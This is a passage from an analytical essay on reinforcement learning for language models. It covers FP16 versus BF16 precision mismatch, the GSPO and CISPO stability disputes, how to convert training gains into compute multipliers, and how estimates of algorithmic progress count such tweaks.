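*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the mismatch to the number format. Most developers train in BF16, which uses 8 of its 16 bits for the range of numbers it can represent and 7 for precision. The older FP16 format uses 5 for range and 10 for precision. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16. BF16 became standard because its wide range makes pre-training more robust. FP16 can round very small gradients to zero, but developers can largely prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large factor and then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

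Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. In the example above, a 2.7-fold error would shrink to about 4%.

Qi and colleagues then compared algorithms on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved in 20–80% of attempts, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO reached 73% in one training library and 84% in another before it collapsed. Token-level truncated importance sampling raised those peaks to 82% and 88%, so the choice of library mattered about as much as the correction. A stricter correction, applied to whole answers, stayed stable but learned slowly and peaked at 95%. In FP16, a basic policy gradient reached 99%, and the algorithms performed almost equally well.

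This is good evidence that some algorithmic gains come from compensating for rounding errors. A new loss that outperforms GRPO in BF16 may only tolerate those errors better, and its advantage could vanish with more precise arithmetic. The precision fix also takes less compute than the corrections. Qi and colleagues estimate that common implementations of the corrections add about 25% to training compute, because the trainer also has to calculate the old probabilities.

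However, the experiment can't show that all good algorithms are equivalent. It used problems chosen so that every sound method approaches 100%, which would hide any difference in the best scores they can reach on harder problems. Competition scores were also similar, but they came from the same small model.

In the larger tests, FP16 made a 14-billion-parameter dense model learn faster and improved training on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. All three algorithms tested on the mixture-of-experts model already corrected for the mismatch, so the results show that FP16 helps such a model even with a correction, but they don't show whether FP16 makes the correction unnecessary.

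Better precision also does not fix staleness. Qi and colleagues made four updates per batch, while MiniMax made 16 and Xiaomi let its rollouts lag by up to four versions of the model. Meanwhile, developers are moving towards lower precision to make generation cheaper. Xiaomi runs the experts in 4-bit precision during generation and applies the same rounding to the trainer's copy, so both programs at least start from identical weights. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that there is pressure to use 8-bit formats and that FP16's narrow range could cause overflows in extremely large models. Better precision can probably replace the mismatch corrections for a small dense model with fairly fresh rollouts, but the evidence does not show that it can do so for the runs in the table.

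### The dispute over GSPO

The Qwen team and Meta's researchers reached opposite conclusions about GSPO's stability. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues report that GRPO failed to converge properly on their 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model unless they used Routing Replay. GSPO trained steadily without it, and skipping it saves memory and communication between chips. For the main comparison, they gave GRPO both Routing Replay and carefully tuned clipping limits, so GSPO's lead is unlikely to come from a poorly configured baseline.

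Meta's GSPO runs on Scout, also a mixture-of-experts model, collapsed and could not be recovered. Zheng and colleagues had attributed the same fault to GRPO.

One possible reason is how the ratio is calculated. The Qwen team says it typically recalculates the old probabilities with the training software, which removes the mismatch from GSPO's ratio. It suggests that GSPO could use the generator's probabilities directly but offers only an intuitive argument for this. Khatri and colleagues define their ratio with the generator's probabilities, so it includes the mismatch as well as the effect of staleness. They also used clipping ranges about ten times as wide, at least on the smaller model, and allowed rollouts to lag by up to eight updates. Any of these differences, or Scout's architecture, could explain the result, but neither team has tested them separately.

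Qi and colleagues found that GSPO stayed stable for longer than GRPO with token-level correction on their small dense model in BF16, but in one library GSPO's gradients turned into invalid numbers after 1,200 steps. This is consistent with GSPO being more tolerant than GRPO but not immune to collapse.

The Qwen team's later work weakens the case that large mixture-of-experts models need GSPO. Its December experiments used the same base model and stayed stable with a token-level loss, clipping and Routing Replay. The team left an alternative, clipping whole answers, for future work, so it has not withdrawn its claim about GSPO. Xiaomi trained a far larger model with token-level ratios and replayed routing. GSPO is one way to cope with changes in expert routing, and Meta's experience shows that it can fail outside Qwen's system.

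Reports on CISPO conflict in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues warn in the December paper that CISPO can make training unstable because it never drops tokens. They did not run CISPO by name, but they tested a nearly identical version without clipping, which kept every token and capped each importance weight at 5. It collapsed with stale data, even with Routing Replay. Yet Meta trained Scout with CISPO for 45,000 GPU-hours without trouble. Meta used a 32-bit output layer, while the Qwen team generated in 8-bit precision, so the size of the mismatch may again explain the difference. Xiaomi's loss, which keeps moderately stale tokens and drops extreme ones, is a sensible compromise, though Xiaomi has not published a comparison with either alternative.

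### How much adoption proves

A few claims in the reports rest on tests of the large model. Xiaomi trained Pro both with and without a frozen router. Without freezing, the load on the busiest expert in one layer rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 updates, and the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. Putting the original router back into the step-20 model restored the balance, strong evidence that changes to the router had caused the problem. Benchmark scores stayed the same after the swap, so the imbalance had not yet harmed the model's answers. The proven benefit of freezing the router is practical, since an uneven load can exhaust a chip's memory, and memory failures did interrupt Xiaomi's runs.

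MiniMax's 32-bit output layer has similar support. It made M1's stalled reward start rising again, and in Meta's study it raised the baseline's projected performance ceiling. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because one came from fixing a production model and the other from a controlled experiment at another company.

The evidence for most other choices is weaker. Xiaomi uses a grading model that compares the solutions to each programming task and gives more credit to the better ones. In a test on Flash, pass rates kept improving with this grader, while answers grew rapidly longer without it. But the test differed from Xiaomi's final run in its batch size (128), its use of programming tasks alone and its method of averaging the loss.

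Developers also adopt modifications faster than evidence from large runs can accumulate, and reports that copy a default from the same paper add little to the evidence from the original experiment. Yao and colleagues published their correction on 5 August 2025, and by 22 August they could list five training libraries that had added it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies its version of GRPO partly by saying that the modifications have become standard in open systems. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) adopts GSPO and repeats the claim that GSPO stabilizes mixture-of-experts models. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for every task, so its results cannot show whether another algorithm would have done worse.

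Independent diagnoses provide stronger evidence. MiniMax found the mismatch while investigating a stalled reward, Yao and colleagues found it in a dense model, and the Qwen team reproduced the collapse in a controlled test. They worked with different models and proposed different remedies. Their agreement strongly suggests that a large run needs some defence against the mismatch, but it does not show which loss is best.

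These reports are also a selective sample, because developers write them about models they release, and a tweak that ruined a run may never appear. Most of the detailed recipes come from Chinese companies, with Mistral and Meta as exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the loss functions, batch sizes or corrections behind their leading models, and they may have abandoned some of these tweaks or found better ones.

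## Converting a training gain into a compute multiplier

The usual measure of how much compute a tweak saves is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. If 1,000 GPU-hours now achieve what used to take 1,500, the multiplier is 1.5. It can't be inferred from a developer's decision to adopt the tweak. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the multiplier the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the improved model and C′ is the estimated compute an unimproved model would need to match its score.

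In a newsletter post on software progress, the research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as actual compute times this multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a budget of 10,000 GPU-hours counts as 15,000. Epoch AI warns that this assumes parallel curves, where the new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability, but the curves in Meta's study are mostly not parallel.

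### From the curve to the multiplier

Solving the S-curve for compute gives the GPU-hours that a run needs to reach pass rate R:

C = C_mid × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B)

The fraction divides the gain made so far by the gain still to come. At the halfway point it equals 1, so C equals C_mid. As R approaches the ceiling A, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the required compute grows without limit.

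The multiplier at R is the old method's C divided by the new method's C. Two runs from the same model share R0. If they also share A and B, the fractions cancel and the multiplier is the ratio of their midpoints, so a tweak that only halves C_mid gives a 2× multiplier at every pass rate. If A or B differs, the multiplier depends on the pass rate at which a researcher compares the runs.

### What a larger batch is worth

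Meta's fits for two batch sizes show how much this choice can matter. In the table, the old method is a batch of 768 rollouts and the new one is a batch of 2,048. Khatri and colleagues don't list the starting pass rate with their fitted values, so the calculation assumes 40%.

| Pass rate | GPU-hours, batch of 768 | GPU-hours, batch of 2,048 | Multiplier for the larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,420 | 8,770 | 0.28 |
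| 55% | 4,100 | 14,270 | 0.29 |
| 58% | 6,460 | 19,860 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 12,100 | 26,230 | 0.46 |
| 60.8% | 28,560 | 30,120 | 0.95 |
| 60.9% | 41,080 | 30,700 | 1.34 |
| 62% | Never | 39,210 | None |

For most of the run, the larger batch needs two to four times as much compute as the smaller one to reach the same pass rate. The two are equal at about 30,000 GPU-hours, when both have a pass rate of 60.8%. At 60.9%, the larger batch has a compute multiplier of 1.34. There is no finite multiplier from 61% upwards, because the smaller batch never reaches 61%.

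Calling the multiplier infinite above 61% would not help much, because it would be infinite at both 62% and 64%, and even for a tweak that raised the ceiling by only a tenth of a percentage point. Gains in the ceiling have to be reported separately, in percentage points.

The multipliers depend little on the assumed starting pass rate. If it is 30%, they are 0.26 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.45 at 60%, although the crossing point moves to the 38,000 GPU-hours calculated earlier.

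The ceiling matters much more. With the other parameters fixed, lowering the smaller batch's ceiling by 0.015 (the variation between Meta's repeats) moves the crossing to about 23,000 GPU-hours, and raising it by the same amount moves it to about 44,000. At a pass rate of 50%, the multiplier only ranges from 0.26 to 0.30, but at 60% it is 0.29 with the higher ceiling and undefined with the lower one. A full refit would also change C_mid and B, which would offset some of this.

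Noise in the measured scores has a similar effect. On the smaller batch's curve, an error of 0.4 points at a pass rate of 50% changes the estimated compute by about 4%. At 60%, where the curve is nearly flat, the same error changes it by 17% to 32%. A multiplier from the middle of the curve is therefore much more reliable than one from near the ceiling, but it is less informative about how the methods compare in a long run.

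### Why a higher B can mislead

Khatri and colleagues describe B as the exponent that determines compute efficiency. In their leave-one-out comparison, ScaleRL had a B of 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If the two versions had the same ceiling and midpoint, the multiplier for CISPO would be

(f / (1 − f))^(1/1.77 − 1/2.01)

where f is the share of the total gain that the run has made. The table gives the compute as a multiple of C_mid.

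| Share of total gain | Compute with B = 1.77 | Compute with B = 2.01 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.46 | 2.98 | 1.16 |
| 95% | 5.28 | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| 99% | 13.41 | 9.84 | 1.36 |

A paper could report this change in B as a loss of 14% or a gain of 36%, depending on where it compared the runs.

B also doesn't determine the midpoint, C_mid. If the steeper run's C_mid were 10% higher, every multiplier in the table would fall by a factor of 1.1. The steeper run would then need less compute than the other run only beyond 80% of the total gain, instead of beyond 50%.

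Meta's own fits include a case in which B is misleading as a measure of efficiency. The run with eight rollouts per prompt has the highest B in the table of large runs, 2.44. The standard run, with 16 rollouts per prompt, has a B of 1.92 and the same midpoint, but its ceiling is higher, 0.610 against 0.585. If both runs start at a pass rate of 40%, the eight-rollout run needs 12% more compute than the standard run to reach 50%, and 71% more to reach 58%. Khatri and colleagues would not rank these two runs by B, because the ceilings are too far apart.

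A ratio of slopes doesn't give a single compute multiplier. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), a post on the returns to reinforcement learning, cites as evidence that ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of GRPO in Meta's comparison. The post uses this only to illustrate how much the algorithm can matter, but it could easily be mistaken for a doubling of efficiency. Suppose two methods have the same score at the same starting compute and improve linearly with the logarithm of compute, one twice as steeply as the other. When the steeper method has used 10 times its starting compute, the other needs 100 times to match it, so the multiplier is 10. When the steeper method has used 100 times its starting compute, the multiplier is 100. These numbers are only illustrative, because real curves flatten long before they would apply.

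### Why separate gains don't multiply

If ten papers each report a multiplier of 1.2 and the gains multiply, a recipe with all ten tweaks would be worth 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2×. Whether the gains multiply depends on what each paper used as its baseline.

Let C₀ be the compute that a plain baseline needs to reach some pass rate, C_X the compute it needs with tweak X, and C_XY the compute it needs with both X and Y. Then

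C₀ / C_XY = (C₀ / C_X) × (C_X / C_XY)

Compute multipliers can always be multiplied together when each tweak is tested on top of the ones before it. But a paper about Y usually tests Y on the plain baseline and reports C₀/C_Y. Using that ratio in place of C_X/C_XY assumes that Y gives the same multiplier with X as without it.

Multiplying the two tweaks' multipliers overstates their combined gain when both fix the same fault, as some seem to in Meta's ablations. If either one alone cuts the compute needed to reach 55% from 4,000 GPU-hours to 2,000, the multiplier of 2 reported in each paper is correct. The product of 4 implies that a run with both tweaks will need 1,000 GPU-hours, but it will still need 2,000.

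Multiplying the multipliers of two tweaks can also give too low a figure. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, generating rollouts took 43.8% of the cost of Xiaomi's larger run, updating the model took 43.5%, and grading took 12.7%. Halving the cost of rollouts alone would give a multiplier of 1.28, and so would halving the cost of updates. The product of the two is 1.64, but doing both would cut the total cost by 43.65%, a multiplier of 1.77. The error is larger when both tweaks remove the same waste, which makes the product too high. This is more likely for the many clipping rules and loss functions that address stale rollouts.

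The factors being multiplied also have to refer to the same pass rate, model, task and unit of compute. The larger batch has a compute multiplier of 0.28× at one pass rate and 0.46× at another, so multiplying a factor measured at a 50% pass rate by one measured at 60% gives a product that doesn't describe any actual run. Davidson and colleagues likewise consider it an open question how much several enhancements help when combined.

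A developer can avoid the problem by testing the complete new recipe against the complete old one. This gives one multiplier at each pass rate for all the changes together, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much each tweak contributed.

### From reinforcement learning compute to total compute

Effective compute normally refers to all of a model's training, and reinforcement learning is only part of it. If reinforcement learning takes a share s of the total under the old method, and a tweak has a multiplier of m within that stage, the multiplier for the total is

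1 / (1 − s + s/m)

This assumes that pre-training stays the same. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, which makes s about 3.6%. The last column shows the limit if reinforcement learning used no compute.

| Share of reinforcement learning in total compute | Total multiplier if m = 1.16 | Total multiplier if m = 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
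| 3.6% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 28% | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

A tweak that doubled the efficiency of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have reduced the total compute by less than 2%.

The share varies between models, and the best share may depend on the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a joint formula for both stages to small chess models. The best share for reinforcement learning under that formula rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises with the total budget and then falls, and pre-training always gets the largest share. Neither result is a safe guide to very large language models,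 but they show that a multiplier for total compute can't simply be carried over from one budget to another.

A developer could also spend the savings on more pre-training. If performance rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of either kind of compute, and the developer always splits the budget optimally, the total multiplier is m^s. For a tweak with m = 2, that is 1.15 at a share of 20% and 1.21 at 28%, slightly more than in the table.

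The calculation changes if the tweak raises the ceiling. The old method can then match the new one only by starting from a better model, which may take far more pre-training. The multiplier for total compute could therefore be larger than the table's limit. In the chess experiments, a lower pre-training loss predicted a higher pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had trained on more data also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A formula relating pre-training loss to pass rate in this way would let a researcher estimate how much extra pre-training a higher ceiling is worth, but none exists for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model.

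Davidson and colleagues do convert gains this way, by estimating how much general training compute would have to increase to achieve the same score. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a 5× increase, even though fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Those figures compare a model that has an enhancement with one that doesn't, so they are weak evidence of the value of replacing one reinforcement learning algorithm with a slightly better one. They also vary greatly by task. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the estimate is above 3,900× for following instructions, but many other language benchmarks showed no gain.

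The share also depends on the unit of compute. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pre-training does. In a comparison of research and training costs, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5–20%.

Xiaomi's larger model has 42 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Its reinforcement learning budget would buy about 1.3 million GPU-hours at $2 each. If the chips were similar to Nvidia's H800, Epoch AI's ranges imply that reinforcement learning took roughly 3–11% of all operations but 8–18% of all GPU-hours. These rough figures leave out the training between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Doubling the efficiency of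 reinforcement learning would save half of its share, whether measured in operations or GPU-hours.

The conversion is harder when a paper reports savings in a unit that covers only part of the compute. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) reports that its method, PrePO, needs a third of the rollout batches or fewer. Under Xiaomi's breakdown of compute, cutting batches to a third gives a 3× multiplier within reinforcement learning if the compute for updates and grading falls in proportion, but only 1.4× if rollout compute alone falls. If reinforcement learning is 10% of total compute, the overall multiplier is 1.07× in the first case and 1.03× in the second.

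*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with new data and grading rubrics. It reports 13.6 times fewer updates, 6.8 times fewer rollouts and about 17 times lower cost than an earlier agent. All three figures may be correct, but only the cost covers the whole training budget, and it also depends on hardware prices.

Whether to include pre-training compute depends on the question. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) plots the same checkpoints with and without the shared pre-training compute. Leaving out that compute makes differences between the methods easier to see, which helps a researcher choose an algorithm. A forecaster estimating effective compute needs to include it.

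### What a paper would have to report

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a higher score can reflect a higher ceiling, better efficiency or a change in how the model was measured. A single score at the end of training doesn't show which of these caused the gain, so it can't be converted into a multiplier. The conversion needs the following information.

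| What to report | Why the multiplier depends on it |
|---|---|
| Pass rate against compute for both methods, including the starting point | The multiplier changes along the curve |
| Multipliers for at least two pass rates that both runs reached | One value can hide a crossing |
| Any difference in ceiling, in points, with the range of data used for the fit | Above the lower ceiling, no finite multiplier exists |
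| All compute for rollouts, updates, grading and discarded answers, in operations and GPU-hours | A saving in one part can add cost in another |
| Results from several seeds, with an error range for the multiplier | Small errors in the score become large errors in compute near the ceiling |
| The gain on a strong recipe as well as on a plain baseline | Other tweaks may already provide the same benefit |
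| Pre-training compute and the share spent on reinforcement learning | The total multiplier depends on that share |

Grading took an eighth of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning budget, though it is easy to overlook when a short program checks the answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) includes grading in the compute budget because a learned verifier can give better feedback but has to run on every answer. The budget should also include any work done before training, such as AdaPrefix-GRPO's measurement of how hard each problem was.

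Much of this takes no extra training. Developers already record the pass rate and chip time during a run, and a researcher can use these records to calculate the multiplier at any pass rate that both methods reached. The repeated runs and the test on a strong recipe require much more compute.

A usable claim might be that, on a named model and problem set, a tweak had a compute multiplier of 1.3 at 50% accuracy and 1.2 at 55%, each with an error range from five seeds. It might also state that the multiplier at 55% fell to 1.05 when the tweak was added to ScaleRL. If reinforcement learning takes 10% of total compute, a developer who already uses ScaleRL could then count the tweak as a multiplier of about 1.005 on total compute.

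## What estimates of algorithmic progress can count

Forecasters usually express algorithmic progress as a yearly multiplier on effective compute, and their multipliers are far larger than any single reinforcement learning tweak could produce. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms and data contribute about 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If reinforcement learning takes 10% of a model's training compute, a tweak that halves the compute needed for that stage equals about eight days of progress at the 10× rate. If reinforcement learning takes half of the compute, the same tweak equals about six and a half weeks.

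### Where the yearly figures come from

Researchers base most of these estimates on released models whose date, training compute and benchmark scores are known, rather than on a list of inventions. Some pick a level of capability and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. If one model needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score and a model released a year later needed 10²⁴, they attribute the tenfold reduction to software. Others fit a statistical model to compute, date and score.

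Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on how researchers average the data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16× a year from the median capability level and about 60× from a weighted average of the same levels. Its author expects about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Forecasters use such figures to project effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes this practice in two earlier models of how AI could speed up its own development.

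A published tweak can affect such an estimate only through the models that used it. If a developer trained with a better loss and its model scored higher, the factor of ten already includes that benefit. Multiplying that factor by the tweak's published gain would count the benefit twice.

These methods also measure reinforcement learning poorly, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they spent on it. Epoch AI lists only a few figures for post-training (everything after pre-training), including an informal estimate of 3× a year that Anthropic gave without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a catalogue of its work on the subject up to September 2026, has no separate estimate for reinforcement learning algorithms.

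### The precedent from pre-training

Pre-training offers the closest precedent for counting tweaks one by one. A 2024 study estimated that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible.

The researchers took a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the normalization or the optimizer. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error on new text. Most changes made less than a 2× difference. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but the changes together delivered only 7.9×.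 Multiplying that by other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better data (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×) brings the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing factor seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage was about 8× at a modest level of performance and 29× at a higher one. They extrapolated this trend to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large compute budget in 2023.

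| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better split of compute between model size and data | 3.7× |
| All the changes with a constant benefit | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, where successive multipliers add up, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. Reaching 22,000× would require a further factor of 6.5.

The total is very uncertain because the largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Varying the gap between the two architectures' fitted exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to nearly 36,000×. The finding that a few changes dominate is more robust, because it held throughout this range.

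A second experiment also found modest gains from algorithmic tweaks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes with public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on each combination using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Each recipe included the tweaks publicly known in its year. Six years of better recipes gave a 3.7× gain, or 1.24× a year, while better data gave a 12× gain.

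### How far this carries over to reinforcement learning

Of the findings about algorithmic progress, the overlap between tweaks carries over best to reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the changes made to the Transformer after its invention gave a combined gain of only 1.3×, although their individual gains multiply to 3.5×. Like tweaks to GRPO, those changes adjust a method that already works, and Meta found a similar overlap in its ablations.

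It is much less clear whether the gains from reinforcement learning tweaks grow with scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning as a whole likely works better at larger scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from rewards, but concedes that the evidence is not conclusive. This argument gives no reason to expect the gap between GRPO and its rivals to widen, since they all need some successful rollouts.

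Epoch AI cites Meta's study as evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale, because better recipes changed the slope of the training curve. But each point on the curves of Gundlach and colleagues is a separate model, with larger models for larger budgets, while each of Meta's curves follows a single run of a single model. A steeper curve in Meta's study shows that the recipe's lead grows as the run continues, but it isn't evidence that the lead would grow with a larger model.

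Gundlach and colleagues also assume that every architecture approaches the same minimum error, so the old method can always catch up with enough compute. In reinforcement learning, two recipes may have different performance ceilings, in which case more compute would not let the one with the lower ceiling catch up.

Their warning that measured progress depends on the baseline also applies to reinforcement learning. In a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. Similarly, papers could keep reporting larger gains over plain GRPO without improving on the recipes that developers already use.

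### What the move to reasoning training was worth

Adopting reinforcement learning for reasoning was a much bigger change than any tweak to it. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute would have produced the same gain. The researchers fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1, then divided that by the estimated compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The ratio was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of around 10×.

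Part of that gain comes from longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Epoch AI compared the two modes and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is 10×, each would contribute roughly 3×, because the two gains multiply.

The estimate also applies only to some kinds of task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains were in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* again found that the measures showing faster progress were concentrated in mathematics and programming.

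This 10× is the gain from having reasoning training at all, and nearly all of it is common to GRPO variants. A forecaster who has already counted it can add only what a tweak contributes beyond the reinforcement learning that o1 already had. Tweaks can add little each year even if the training stage they modify produces very large gains.

### What a 2× tweak would buy

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated how quickly scores rise with reinforcement learning compute by reading the slopes off charts OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. In the o1 chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart that includes o3 shows a similar slope, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase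 in compute.

Sixty points over four tenfold steps is 15 points per step. A 2× tweak would add 15 × log₁₀ 2, or about 4.5 points, and a 1.2× tweak about 1.2 points. These figures apply to the middle of the curve, and the same tweaks would add fewer points near the ceiling.

Ord found that generating 100 times as many tokens per answer raised scores as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. By that rule, a tweak that matches doubling the reinforcement learning raises scores as much as generating √2, or about 1.4, times as many tokens. A developer could use the tweak to keep the old score while generating about 29% fewer tokens. Since developers pay for tokens every time someone uses the model, this could be worth more than the saving in training.

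Tweaks to reinforcement learning save a larger share of total training compute when that stage uses more of it. Ord thinks leading developers are probably not far from using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply the whole training run's compute by 5.5, making further scaling harder and tweaks more valuable.

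Epoch AI replied that Ord's slope rests on a few data points from charts without absolute compute figures. It also argued that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while that stage was still cheap, and that better tasks and training environments have probably steepened the curve since. The reply is a good reason not to treat 4.5 points as a constant. It is weaker evidence for the value of a new loss function, because much of the improvement it describes comes from better tasks and environments.

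### How much credit to give a tweak

One position is that published tweaks should count for almost nothing. The best argument for it is that the yearly estimates already include the tweaks developers adopted, and that the remaining gains are small and overlap. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, holds a similar view of pre-training. He estimates that core algorithmic changes other than the Transformer have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He considers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards important but not really measurable as an efficiency gain.

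Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a great deal of experience training language models. In 2025, he wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. He guessed that together they amount to about 4× a year. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, objects that seven years at that rate would give 16,000×, and suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use might fall from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, although that gain is already counted in its growth in compute.

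Forecasters can make the same mistake with reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer generates rollouts in 8-bit precision, which takes less compute but increases the mismatch between generation and training, and then has to correct for that mismatch. A forecaster who counts the faster generation as one gain and the correction as another has counted the same saving twice.

A less dismissive position is to count only whole recipes tested at scale, which avoids the problem of overlap and guards against ideas that fail in larger runs. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

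The main drawback is that very few such tests exist. Meta's comparison of five recipes is the best public one, but Meta tuned the winner, ScaleRL, on the same model it used for the comparison. The estimated rate of progress also depends on the baseline. ScaleRL's lead over plain GRPO would suggest fast progress since 2024, while its smaller lead over MiniMax's recipe would suggest much slower progress since mid-2025. The second comparison is more relevant to a forecast because developers will be improving on recipes like MiniMax's.

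The opposite view is that small tests understate the value of tweaks that mainly improve stability. Patel and Han argue this for pre-training, even though their own experiment found small efficiency gains from better recipes. They argue that model research mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable at all, since gradients explode and memory runs out as models and clusters grow. Gundlach and colleagues similarly note that some changes with modest efficiency gains made training considerably more reliable. They add that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals in small runs but better in large ones, in which case small tests would lead researchers to discard it.

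Meta's results show how this could happen in reinforcement learning. Meta's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, while ScaleRL was stable at 100,000. A safeguard that prevents such a breakdown might show no gain (a multiplier of 1) in a 4,000-hour test, even if a developer couldn't use the rest of its compute budget without it.

This argument is right about some tweaks, but it can be used to excuse any tweak that fails a small test. A tweak should get credit for stability only if it prevents a breakdown that occurs without it. Even then, it may deserve only part of the credit, since GSPO and token-level losses with replayed routing have each stabilized similar models. Estimates can also count the same gain twice. If a tweak lets a developer use ten times as much compute, that increase is already included in the actual compute, and counting the tweak as a separate 10× multiplier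 would make the total gain 100×.

### Methods that laboratories keep to themselves

All these positions concern published tweaks, but the most important methods may be unpublished. The best recent evidence for this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

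METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4×. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

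This makes it plausible that leading companies have valuable methods that outsiders cannot test, but it does not show that better reinforcement learning algorithms are among them. The redacted evidence could equally be about data, training environments, pre-training or the software that runs the chips. Estimates based on released models have the advantage that a model's scores reflect secret methods as well as published ones, but they can't show which methods those were.

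### How long algorithmic work could extend the gains

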